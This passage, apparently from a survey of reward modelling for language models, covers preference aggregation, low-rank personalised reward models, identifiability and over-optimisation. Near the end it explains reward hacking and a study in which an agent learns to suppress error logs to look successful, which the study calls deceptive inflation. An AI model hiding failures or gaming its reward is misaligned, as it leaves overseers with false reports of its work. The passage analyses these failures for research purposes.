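The first part measures the information that the features discard. The second measures how far the remaining rates are from any that a reward function could produce. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound for each part. As the features become finer, the first bound falls because the features discard less information, and the second rises because they expose more cycles.

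The three-response cycle shows both effects. When the features distinguish all three responses, they discard no information, and the conflict adds 0.057 to the loss per comparison. If the features can't distinguish A from C, B beats the merged response 50% of the time on average, because it loses to A two thirds of the time and beats C two thirds of the time. The cycle is then no longer visible, but discarding the information that would have revealed it also adds 0.057 to the loss per comparison.

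The total loss is the same in both cases. In general, finer features can't raise the lowest achievable loss if they keep every distinction the coarser ones made, because a reward model can still assign the old scores. But they change how the loss divides between the two parts, and can increase the share due to conflict.

Dong and colleagues ran experiments on simulated preferences and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot responses. For the real data, the features came from two small pretrained text encoders. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the loss from discarded information fell and the loss from conflict rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Since the best possible total can't rise when finer features keep the old distinctions, the increase at higher dimensions probably came from how they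 fitted the scores. They used gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped short of the best fit when there were more scores to learn. In the DPO version, they held the language model fixed instead of refitting it for each dimension. Coarser features might still do better on new data because they overfit less, but these experiments measured the loss on the data used for fitting.

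The split can still help diagnose why a reward model fits its data badly. The model may need better features, or its annotators may disagree in ways that no score can capture. A larger network helps only with the first problem.

### Rewards with a mean and a spread

Another approach uses a single model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each response. The usual version predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and computes preference rates from them using Thurstone's model. A response that some people love and others hate should then get a large $s$.

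Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, and the reward model had no information about which criterion they had used. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The second and third columns below are for ordinary reward models. The last column is for models that predict a mean and a spread for each response's reward, and it gives the share of the variation in rewards that differences between responses explain.

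| Training pairs | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The share fell sharply when the two kinds of judgment were mixed, so the model had detected the conflict without labels for it. The spread also helped avoid harmful responses. One variant of the model predicts probabilities for a set of fixed reward levels. It gave the harmful response a higher average reward on 32.1% of jailbreaks. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its reward distribution instead reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

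However, comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding a constant to every mean leaves all preference rates unchanged, as it does with a single annotator, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. The share in the table doesn't depend on that scale, because it is a ratio of variances.

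The ambiguity is greater when each prompt has few responses. If we treat each response separately, three responses have three means and three standard deviations. Setting the zero point and the unit by convention leaves four unknowns, but there are only three preference rates to estimate them from. Narrowing them down further requires features shared with other prompts.

Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity with two questions on an absolute scale, which they call anchors. For example, annotators could say whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If these answers correspond to thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the proportion of people who place the response above threshold $\tau_k$ is

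$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model. Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two linear equations with the solution

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1 .$$

If the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1, a response that 98% of people find acceptable and 2% find good has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.24. With 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 1.97 because opinions differ much more. These answers are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation without any comparisons, though adding comparisons makes the estimates more precise. The method assumes that opinions follow a normal distribution, and two questions can't show whether a large spread comes from two opposed camps or from a broad range of views.

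In the paper's experiments on preference data, the anchors came from another reward model or an AI judge rather than from a range of people. The model or judge gave each response a single score, which Fang and colleagues compared with two cutoffs. The resulting labels can set the zero point and the unit, but information about how much people disagree about a given response has to come from the split votes in the comparisons, which the method keeps as proportions. On four datasets with diverging preferences, they report better reward models and better results in later training than with the alternatives they tried. The gain may come partly from the extra supervision by another model.

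### The case for a single reward

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why reward models trained on pooled comparisons work as well as they do despite these problems. Developers usually have only one person judge each pair, so every recorded preference rate is 0 or 1. If the data cover all pairs among a set of responses, a response's Borda count is then the share of opponents it beat. They prove that the fitted reward ranks first any response that beat all the others, and that it reproduces the whole ranking whenever the recorded verdicts contain no cycles.

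The majority in this theorem is a majority of recorded verdicts, and each pair has only one verdict. In the earlier example, 51% of people ranked the responses A, B, C and 49% ranked them B, C, A. If a different random person judges each pair, A beats both others in only 26% of datasets, B beats both others in 49%, and the remaining 25% contain a cycle. The theorem therefore shows that the fit follows the majority in its data, but that majority may not reflect what most people want.

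Xiao and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to collect several verdicts on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. With enough annotators, the recorded choices match the population's majority choices, and A comes first. The fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many opponents they beat in majority votes. But a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%, and the method doesn't record how strongly people feel, so a chatbot trained this way would still leave out the Pell Grant.

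A single reward function comes closer to people's average reward when they disagree only mildly. If half of the annotators have a reward gap of 1 between two responses and the rest are indifferent, the pooled preference rate is 61.6%, close to the 62.2% that a single person with the average gap of 0.5 would give. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by average reward if the differences between people amount to independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Conditions like these seem plausible for clarity or basic correctness, but much less so for politics or humour.

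Developers may also need a single reward because they don't know who will use the language model, or because they want everyone to get the same standard of truth or safety. Shirali and colleagues argue that the average of the groups' rewards is then the natural target, because comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a constant. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change which response has the highest average, but it can change which group is worst off, so a rule that maximises the lowest group's reward depends on constants that comparisons don't determine. But computing the average requires knowing which verdicts came from the same kind of person, which pooled data don't record.

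## Can low-rank models recover the preferences of individual people?

Preference data are more informative when each record includes an anonymous ID for the person who made the judgment. Developers can then check whether people who prefer blunt answers to one prompt also prefer them for other prompts, which they can't do with pooled data. But each person usually judges only a handful of pairs, far too few to train a separate reward model for each person.

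### The people-by-responses table

People's rewards form a table with a row for each person and a column for each response to each prompt. A comparison gives noisy evidence about the difference between two cells in one row, and each person has compared very few of the responses.

To fill in the rest, researchers assume that everyone's reward is a weighted mix of the same few functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{iB}\,\phi_B(x,y).$$

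The functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_B$ are the same for everyone, and only the weights $w_{i1}, \dots, w_{iB}$ are specific to person $i$, so the table has rank at most $B$. With 1,000 people and 50,000 responses, the table has 50 million cells. At rank 5, each person has 5 weights and each response has 5 shared scores, so $5 \times 51{,}000 = 255{,}000$ numbers determine every cell.

Suppose we already know two shared functions, one for detail and one for warmth. In one pair, the first answer scores 2 higher on detail and the same on warmth. If a person prefers it 73% of the time, its reward for them is 1 higher, so their weight on detail is 0.5. In another pair, the first answer scores 2 higher on warmth only, and the same person prefers it 88% of the time, so their weight on warmth is 1. If the first answer in a third pair scores 3 higher on detail and 1 lower on warmth, its reward is $3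 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$ higher, and this person should prefer it 62% of the time.

### How many comparisons does each person need?

Statisticians studied this problem before anyone applied it to language models, with shoppers and films in mind. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, and Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, independently analysed methods that fit a low-rank table to many people's comparisons by limiting its nuclear norm. For $n_1$ people, $n_2$ items and rank $r$, Park and colleagues prove that each person must supply about

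$$r\left(1 + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)$$

comparisons, and that this is enough up to a constant and logarithmic factors. In the example, this is 255 comparisons per person. Ranking 50,000 items for one person in isolation would take on the order of 500,000. With a million people, the formula gives only about 5 each, because together they supply nearly all the evidence about the items.

The logarithmic factors are about 117 here, so the guarantee is much weaker than one would expect from the number 255. The theorem also requires that no cell appears in far more comparisons than average. It bounds the error averaged over all people and pairs, so a few people's rows could be very inaccurate without raising that average much.

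Each new text response has an empty column, just as an unseen prefix has an empty row in the reward matrix, so researchers have to compute the shared functions from the text itself.

### LoRe, step by step

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds a low-rank model from an existing reward model. It freezes the reward model's body, which turns each prompt and response into 4,096 features, and replaces the single scalar head with $B$ heads, each of which computes one function shared by everyone.

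The first step is to train the heads and many people's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss on each person's own comparisons. The loss is averaged within each person before it is summed across people, so people who judged more pairs don't count for more. Each person's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. With five heads and 1,000 people, this step fits about 25,500 parameters. The researchers chose the number of heads, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data.

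The second step keeps the heads fixed and uses a new person's few comparisons to fit only the $B$ weights. This is a logistic regression with constraints, which a computer can solve quickly and reliably.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. PersonalLLM had 2,000 simulated users. In Reddit TL;DR, 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. From PRISM, they used data from 1,286 participants. In each dataset, half of the users supplied the data for the first step and the other half served as new users.

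They compared LoRe with the existing reward model, with a single new head trained on everyone's comparisons, and with two other personalised methods, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) and variational preference learning (VPL). In VPL, a network condenses a person's comparisons into a list of numbers that the reward model takes as input. The table gives accuracy on new users' held-out comparisons. The PersonalLLM results are for the most diverse users, and the TL;DR results use 150 training comparisons per worker.

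| | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per new user | 9 | 50 | about 4 |
| Existing reward model | 76.1% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| One head for everyone | 86.4% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

On TL;DR, LoRe's advantage over a single head fell from 6.2 points with 100 training comparisons per worker to 2.4 points with more, because the extra data helped the single head much more than LoRe. Each worker had about 2,000 comparisons available for training, so using them all might have narrowed the gap further.

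The PRISM result is the most impressive and the hardest to explain, because four verdicts have only 16 possible outcomes, too few to determine a person's weights precisely. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes methods of this kind for estimating each person's weights in isolation and treating the estimates as certain, and instead represents the uncertainty explicitly.

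### Ideal points and reward features

PAL uses an older idea from psychology, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever response is closer to it. Each ideal point is a mixture of a few prototypes. This looks different from a weighted sum of functions, but the two are closely related. If a person's ideal answer has $a$ words and the reward for an answer of $L$ words is the negative squared distance, then

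$$-(L-a)^2 = -L^2 + 2aL - a^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in comparisons. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of two shared functions, $L^2$ and $L$, and only the weight on $L$ differs between people. The same expansion works in more dimensions.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum as LoRe but trains the whole network, Gemma 1.1 2B, to produce the shared functions. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated users, the model predicted their other choices about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

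They also prove a bound on the gap between the average loss on the training data and the loss over the whole population. With a fixed set of people, the bound doesn't shrink to zero however many comparisons each person makes, since those people may not be typical. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. But such data would be no better than pooled data for learning the shared functions, because no two comparisons would come from the same person. A dataset therefore needs many people and several comparisons from each.

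### The shared functions have no fixed identity

In the example with detail and warmth, a person had weights of 0.5 and 1. We can replace the two functions with their sum and their difference, and give this person weights of 0.75 and −0.25:

$$0.75\,(\phi_1 + \phi_2) - 0.25\,(\phi_1 - \phi_2) = 0.5\,\phi_1 + \phi_2 .$$

If we convert everyone's weights in the same way, every reward stays the same, so we can't use comparisons to distinguish the two descriptions. In general, we can mix the shared functions with any invertible $B$-by-$B$ matrix, as long as we adjust the weights with its inverse. At rank 5, the matrix has 25 entries, so 25 of the 255,000 numbers are redundant.

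Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out this ambiguity in their method, PReF. They add a penalty on the squared size of each person's weights, which discourages extreme values and made training more stable. But rotating the functions and weights together doesn't change this penalty, so the penalty can't single out one set of functions.

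LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, but this doesn't uniquely determine the shared functions or the weights either. Suppose the shared functions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ fit the data. The more extreme functions $1.5\phi_1 - 0.5\phi_2$ and $1.5\phi_2 - 0.5\phi_1$ then fit equally well. A person who put all the weight on $\phi_1$ now has weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which also satisfy the constraint.

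With enough suitable data, comparisons can determine each person's reward gaps between responses, and also the full set of reward functions that can be made by combining the shared ones. They don't determine which functions in that set are the basic ones. So a developer can't conclude from a fitted function that people have a separate value called "formality", or from a weight of 0.6 that someone cares about formality more than most people do.

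Naming the directions that a low-rank model learns requires other evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and used GPT-4 to label each direction from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" resembled the traits they had given their simulated users. Real people have no assigned traits to check the labels against, and the directions would change with the mix of people and responses in the dataset.

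### When developers know something about each person

Another approach predicts a person's weights from known characteristics, such as age or education. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, call their version LoCo-RLHF. If $z$ lists the person's characteristics and $\phi(x,y)$ the features of the prompt and response, the reward is

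$$r(z,x,y) = z^{\top}\,\Theta\,\phi(x,y),$$

where the matrix $\Theta$ has low rank. With 50 characteristics, 4,096 text features and rank 5, this leaves 20,705 free numbers instead of 204,800. A new person doesn't have to compare anything, but two people with the same recorded characteristics always get the same rewards.

Unlike the shared functions in LoRe, $\Theta$ is identifiable, because $z$ and $\phi$ are known and can't be mixed. This requires the data to vary in every combination of personal characteristics and differences between responses. This holds if both vary in all directions and people see pairs chosen independently of their characteristics. If only older people judged medical answers, we couldn't learn from the data what younger people want from them.

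The method has three stages. It first fits a low-rank $\Theta$ to part of the data, to find which combinations of characteristics and features matter. It then re-estimates the reward within that smaller space using the remaining data. Finally, it chooses responses pessimistically, by their lowest plausible reward, as Zhu and colleagues proposed for a single reward function. Lee and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best possible choices is at most proportional to

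$$\sqrt{\frac{(d_z + d_\phi)\,r + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $d_z$ and $d_\phi$ are the numbers of characteristics and text features and $n$ is the number of comparisons. Without the low-rank assumption, the product $d_z d_\phi$ takes the place of $(d_z + d_\phi)\,r$. In the example, the low-rank bound needs about a tenth as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The proof also assumes bounded features and a starting estimate already close to the truth.

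The same model can help when the users differ from the annotators. If college students supplied the comparisons but the chatbot is for young children, developers can average the predicted rewards over the children's characteristics. This works only if the annotators varied enough to show how preferences change with age. In simulations and on PersonalLLM, the method lost less reward than the alternatives, especially when the true rank was low and there were many features.

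### How reliable is each labeller?

The simplest low-rank table has rank 1, so everyone shares one reward function and differs only in how strongly and in which direction they follow it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study this case with known labellers. Labeller $k$ has a trust value $\alpha_k$ and prefers the first item with probability

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R_1 - R_2)\big).$$

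A large positive value means a consistent labeller, zero means random answers, and a negative value means someone who systematically prefers the lower-reward item.

The data provably determine the rewards and trust values together, up to adding a constant to all rewards, and multiplying all rewards by a nonzero number while dividing all trust values by it. This result requires that a chain of comparisons links all the items, that a chain of shared comparisons links all the labellers whose trust isn't zero, and that each shared comparison involves two items with different rewards.

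If labellers don't share comparisons, their choices may not determine which option is best. Suppose one labeller compares only A and B, preferring A 73% of the time, and another compares only B and C, preferring B 88% of the time. If both have a trust of 1, rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit. If the second labeller instead has a trust of −1, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 fit just as well, making C the best. Having the second labeller compare A and B too would resolve this. If they preferred A 73% of the time, the two labellers would have equal trust, and if they preferred it 27% of the time, the two would judge in opposite directions.

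Labellers in the paper's experiments shared no comparisons. A single network scored all the items, which links the labellers during training, but Hosseini and colleagues note that this doesn't prove identifiability. Identifiability would follow under a stronger assumption, for example that the reward is linear in known features and each labeller's pairs determine the weights up to scale.

Even with shared comparisons, multiplying every reward and every trust value by −1 leaves the fit to the data unchanged. The method chooses a direction by starting with equal trust and all rewards at zero, so that the majority of labellers decides. In simulations, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one adversarial one, but never with one reliable labeller and three adversarial ones. The other experiments used simulated robots, not language models.

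This convention is a problem for opinions because the method cannot distinguish an adversary from someone who honestly holds the opposite view. The method would reverse that person's verdicts and count them as support for the majority.

### Do real preferences have low rank?

Much of the evidence comes from simulated users that researchers built from a few functions, so it can't establish whether low-rank models recover the preferences of individual people. The PersonalLLM users in the LoRe experiments are weighted mixes of ten reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so their table has rank at most 10 and meets LoRe's constraint exactly. Barreto and colleagues made each simulated user like or dislike each of 13 text features, so the rank is at most 13. They also ran tests with reward models in place of users, but each reward model already averages over many people.

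Shenfeld and colleagues found that accuracy on PRISM levelled off beyond about six shared functions. A few patterns may describe most people, or the test's 40 comparisons per user may have been too few to estimate more weights. The labels were also partly synthetic. PReF requires participants to judge the same pairs, which those in PRISM didn't do, so a language model playing the participants supplied 50 judgments per prompt. The model may have made people's preferences look simpler than they are. LoRe can use the original data because its heads apply the same text features to everyone's comparisons.

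PReF was also tested with 28 real people, who each made 15 comparisons and then chose between GPT-4o's ordinary answers and personalised ones. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). Comparing them with answers tailored to somebody else would show how much of this gain came from fitting each volunteer's own preferences.

Some real datasets contain little disagreement to model. On a version of the TL;DR data, Chen and colleagues found that models with one, five and ten prototypes had accuracies of 59.3%, 59.7% and 59.5% on known users. They attribute this to how such data are collected. Labellers followed strict instructions, and the project kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. A low rank in these data may therefore reflect the instructions more than people's preferences.

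As with the reward matrix, a better test would use a block of data with few missing entries, so many people would need to judge the same responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes such a dataset for open-ended questions. Its annotators often disagreed about which response was better.

### People unlike the others

Suppose 990 people care only about an answer's quality, and 10 use screen readers and care only about whether it avoids tables. A model that gives each person a weight on one shared reward function will learn quality as that function. When two answers are equally good but only one contains a table, the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either, whatever the person's weight. More comparisons from a screen-reader user won't help, because no weight on quality can represent a preference for avoiding tables.

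The average accuracy would hardly reveal this. If the model is right 90% of the time for the 990 people and 50% for the other 10, its average is 89.6%. Adding a second function would solve the problem, but even perfect predictions for those 10 people would raise the average by only 0.5 points, so a developer who chooses the rank by average accuracy may leave the second function out.

Recommender systems have a similar problem. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes how low-rank completion can suppress a small group's preferences. If few other users have rated the group's favourite items, filling in their missing ratings with zeros can give the lowest-rank matrix.

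One remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each group and weight the groups equally. *P-GenRM* (2026) does this for a personalised reward model that isn't low-rank, using groups in PRISM with between 18 and 930 samples. The equally weighted accuracy was 65.2%, close to the ordinary average of 65.3%, so the model was about as accurate for small groups as for large ones. It could still be inaccurate for a person who fits none of the groups.

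Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods, though not LoRe, on three datasets. They counted users as a minority if they agreed with the majority less than half the time. The only clear minority users were in PersonalLLM, where each "user" was a reward model or a mix of them and so, unlike people, was perfectly consistent. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well and protected minority users, while VPL adapted quickly to new users but didn't protect minorities. Personalisation also lowered performance on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%.

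A separate reward model for each person isn't limited by shared functions, so it can learn an unusual preference, but it can't learn from other people's comparisons. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, separate models needed about 25 times as much data per user as PReF to reach the same accuracy.

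## When does an ambiguous reward lead to worse behaviour?

An ambiguity in the reward does harm only when some reward function that fits the data leads to a worse decision than the true reward function would. Whether this happens depends on how developers use the scores. The table lists four changes to the rewards that developers can't detect from some kinds of preference data, and shows how each affects three common uses of the scores.

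| Change to the rewards | Best of N responses | Penalised training | Comparing scores across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | No effect | No effect | Can reverse the order |
| One positive multiple for all prompts | No effect | Same as changing $\beta$ | Keeps the order |
| A different multiple for each prompt | No effect | Same as a different $\beta$ for each prompt | Can reverse the order |
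| Any order-preserving change within a prompt | No effect | Usually changes the result | Can reverse the order |

### Constants, scale and order

The entries for penalised training follow from the solution that Rafailov and colleagues use, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when they are normalised. Multiplying the rewards by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, because $cr/\beta = r/(\beta/c)$. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the reference model writes each a third of the time, and $\beta = 1$. The best language model then writes them 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. Doubling the rewards or halving $\beta$ changes this to 88%, 12% and 0.2%.

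Developers usually choose $\beta$ by trial, so an unknown reward scale does little harm if it is the same for all prompts. A scale that varies between prompts is harder to correct. If annotators are twice as erratic about poems as about facts, the fitted reward gaps between poems are half as large as they should be, and training treats poems as if $\beta$ were twice as high.

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This removes both the constant and the scale. Without the scale, a meaningless difference can count as much as a large one. In a group of two, scores of 3.0 and 3.1 become −1 and +1, and so do scores of 0 and 10.

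Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so inflated scores can't increase its distance from the reference model. That distance depends only on N and is usually given as $\ln N - (N-1)/N$.

The data don't determine how scores compare across prompts. If two language models answer the same prompts, the constants cancel in the difference between their average scores, though prompts with a large scale still dominate that difference. The constants don't cancel if the models answer different prompts, so one model may have a higher average only because its prompts have larger constants.

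### Potential shaping during training

Potential shaping doesn't change which language model is best, but it can change how easily training finds it. Many algorithms adjust a token's probability in proportion to the reward that remains from that point. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ that is zero at complete responses subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the reward remaining at prefix $s$, whichever token comes next. This changes the noise in the updates but not their average. The noise usually falls if $\Phi(s)$ is close to the average remaining reward, but training may need many more samples if $\Phi(s)$ is far from it.

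If an algorithm discounts later rewards, the way a reward is split across tokens can even change which response is optimal. In the earlier example with two-token responses, AA had a reward of 4 and BA a reward of 1. One split gave −10 for a first A and +10 for a first B, then +14 for a second-token A after A and −9 for one after B. If the second token's reward counts for 80%, AA is worth $-10 + 0.8 \times 14 = 1.2$ and BA is worth $10 - 0.8 \times 9 = 2.8$. With the whole reward on the last token, AA would still be worth more, at 3.2 compared with 0.8. Including the discount in the definition of shaping, as Skalse and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

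### Low error on the data, large loss after training

A more serious problem arises when training moves the language model towards text that the comparisons barely cover. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's responses cite an invented source. These responses have a true reward of −5, but the reward model gives them 5. It correctly gives all other responses 0. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain a response with an invented source, so the mistake would barely affect the results of a test on held-out pairs.

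After penalised training, the share of responses with invented sources is

$$\frac{0.001\, e^{5/\beta}}{0.999 + 0.001\, e^{5/\beta}} .$$

The share of responses with an invented source is 1% for $\beta = 2$, 13% for $\beta = 1$ and 96% for $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the average score has risen to 4.8 while the average true reward has fallen to −4.8. Best-of-N sampling has the same weakness, because it selects a response with an invented source whenever one appears among the samples. This happens less than 2% of the time with 16 samples, but 63% of the time with 1,000.

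Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model that is accurate on average can still lead to a large loss, because training concentrates on responses whose scores are much too high. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, as it does in the example.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly. The weights that fit best then depend on which responses the annotators compared. Once training has changed the language model's responses, other weights would fit better, so RLHF can fail to find the best language model even with unlimited comparisons of the original responses.

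Developers can collect new comparisons as the language model changes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports this with an error bound that depends on both the reward model's training error and how well the data cover the trained model's responses. But according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

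### How far can optimisation go?

Over-optimisation occurs when a reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. In the classic experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its labels. As a language model optimised against one of these moved away from its starting point, the fixed model's score first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, then fell. DPO and similar methods show the same pattern, although they have no separate reward model.

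Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons used to train a reward model. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. They then used each smaller model for best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average score that the 70B model gave the selected responses at any N.

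This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 80.3% for a plain square root. The test couldn't separate the two logarithmic formulas at that size, but it could for the two larger models when the verdicts had no noise.

The paper's theory treats rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence of $K$, the average gain over the reference model is at most

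$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the highest of $n$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%. Allowing much more divergence than $\ln(pM)$ therefore adds risk without adding much possible gain.

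The good fit doesn't confirm this explanation. In the theory, comparing responses gives no information about responses that weren't compared. But the experiment used new prompts, so all the gains came from features that the network had learned to generalise. The experiment also only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed language model, and didn't train a model against the rewards.

In the proof, each response's score is its expected true reward, given the comparisons and the assumed distribution of rewards, so a response that nobody has compared gets the average score. If those assumptions are correct, choosing the highest-scoring response can't lower the true reward on average, however many responses there are to choose from. So when over-optimisation occurs, the trained reward model's scores aren't expectations of this kind, and they tend to be too high for the responses that optimisation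 selects.

### When labellers see only part of what happened

Errors can also persist where data are plentiful, if the people who judge can't see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a person who sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, but not the full course of events $z$ behind it. The person has a belief $B(z \mid o)$ about what happened, and judges by the expected total reward

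$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(o) = \sum_z B(z \mid o)\, G(z),$$

where $G(z)$ is the true total. If each course of events always produces the same observation, unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons teach an ordinary reward model $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, up to a constant. The person's beliefs about the unseen part have become part of the reward.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers for a reward of 1 and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and suppressing a real error subtracts another 1 in this version. After a suppressed failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. If the person thinks a hidden failure has probability $q$, they value this log at $-5q + (1-q) = 1 - 6q$.

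| After the drivers, the agent | True reward, case 1 | Learned reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 | Learned reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the installation works half the time and $q = 0.5$. The learned reward favours hiding errors, because a hidden failure looks better than a visible one when $q$ is below 5/6. In case 2, the installation works 10% of the time and $q = 0.9$. Stopping would be best, but it looks so suspicious that the agent attempts the installation anyway and leaves any errors visible.

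Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which an agent accepts a worse outcome to avoid looking worse than it is. Suppose an agent is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true one. They prove that it must show at least one of these faults when compared with an agent that is optimal for the true reward but not for the learned one. The argument also applies to DPO.

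Developers who knew $B$ exactly could correct for the person's beliefs, but the comparisons might still not determine the true totals. Adding a function to the true totals leaves the comparisons unchanged if its average under the person's belief is zero for every observation, provided that the new totals are still sums of rewards for individual states. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons determine only the average total reward of these two kinds of success. If the person thinks them equally likely, totals of 1 for success with errors visible and 21 for success with errors suppressed fit as well as 11 for both. An agent trained on the totals of 1 and 21 would suppress errors.

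Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change the best behaviour, because the data lack information about what the person wants.

Sometimes the ambiguity disappears. In a second example, an agent installs NumPy, a Python package, and the log looks the same whether the installation succeeded or was never attempted. The same states also occur in other sequences of events that the person can identify, and the rewards in those sequences determine the missing values. This result requires the assumption that the total reward is the sum of the state rewards.

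In four small tests with a simulated person, ordinary RLHF never found the best action. Modelling the person's beliefs found it in three of them, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these to luck because the reward was still ambiguous. The agents chose among only a few actions, so the tests illustrate the theory but don't show how often language models develop either fault.

### When the environment changes

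A reward can also fail when developers learn it in one environment and use it in another. Some data reveal only an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that such data put no limit on the action's average reward in a new environment if the outcomes have different probabilities there. For any function $L(s,a)$, some reward function has the same averages as the true one in the old environment, but has average $L(s,a)$ in the new one for every state $s$ and action $a$ whose outcome probabilities changed.

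Suppose a command succeeds half the time, with a reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 2, but a reward of −13 for success and 17 for failure gives the same average. If the command succeeds 90% of the time in a new environment, the first pair averages 3.6 and the second −10.

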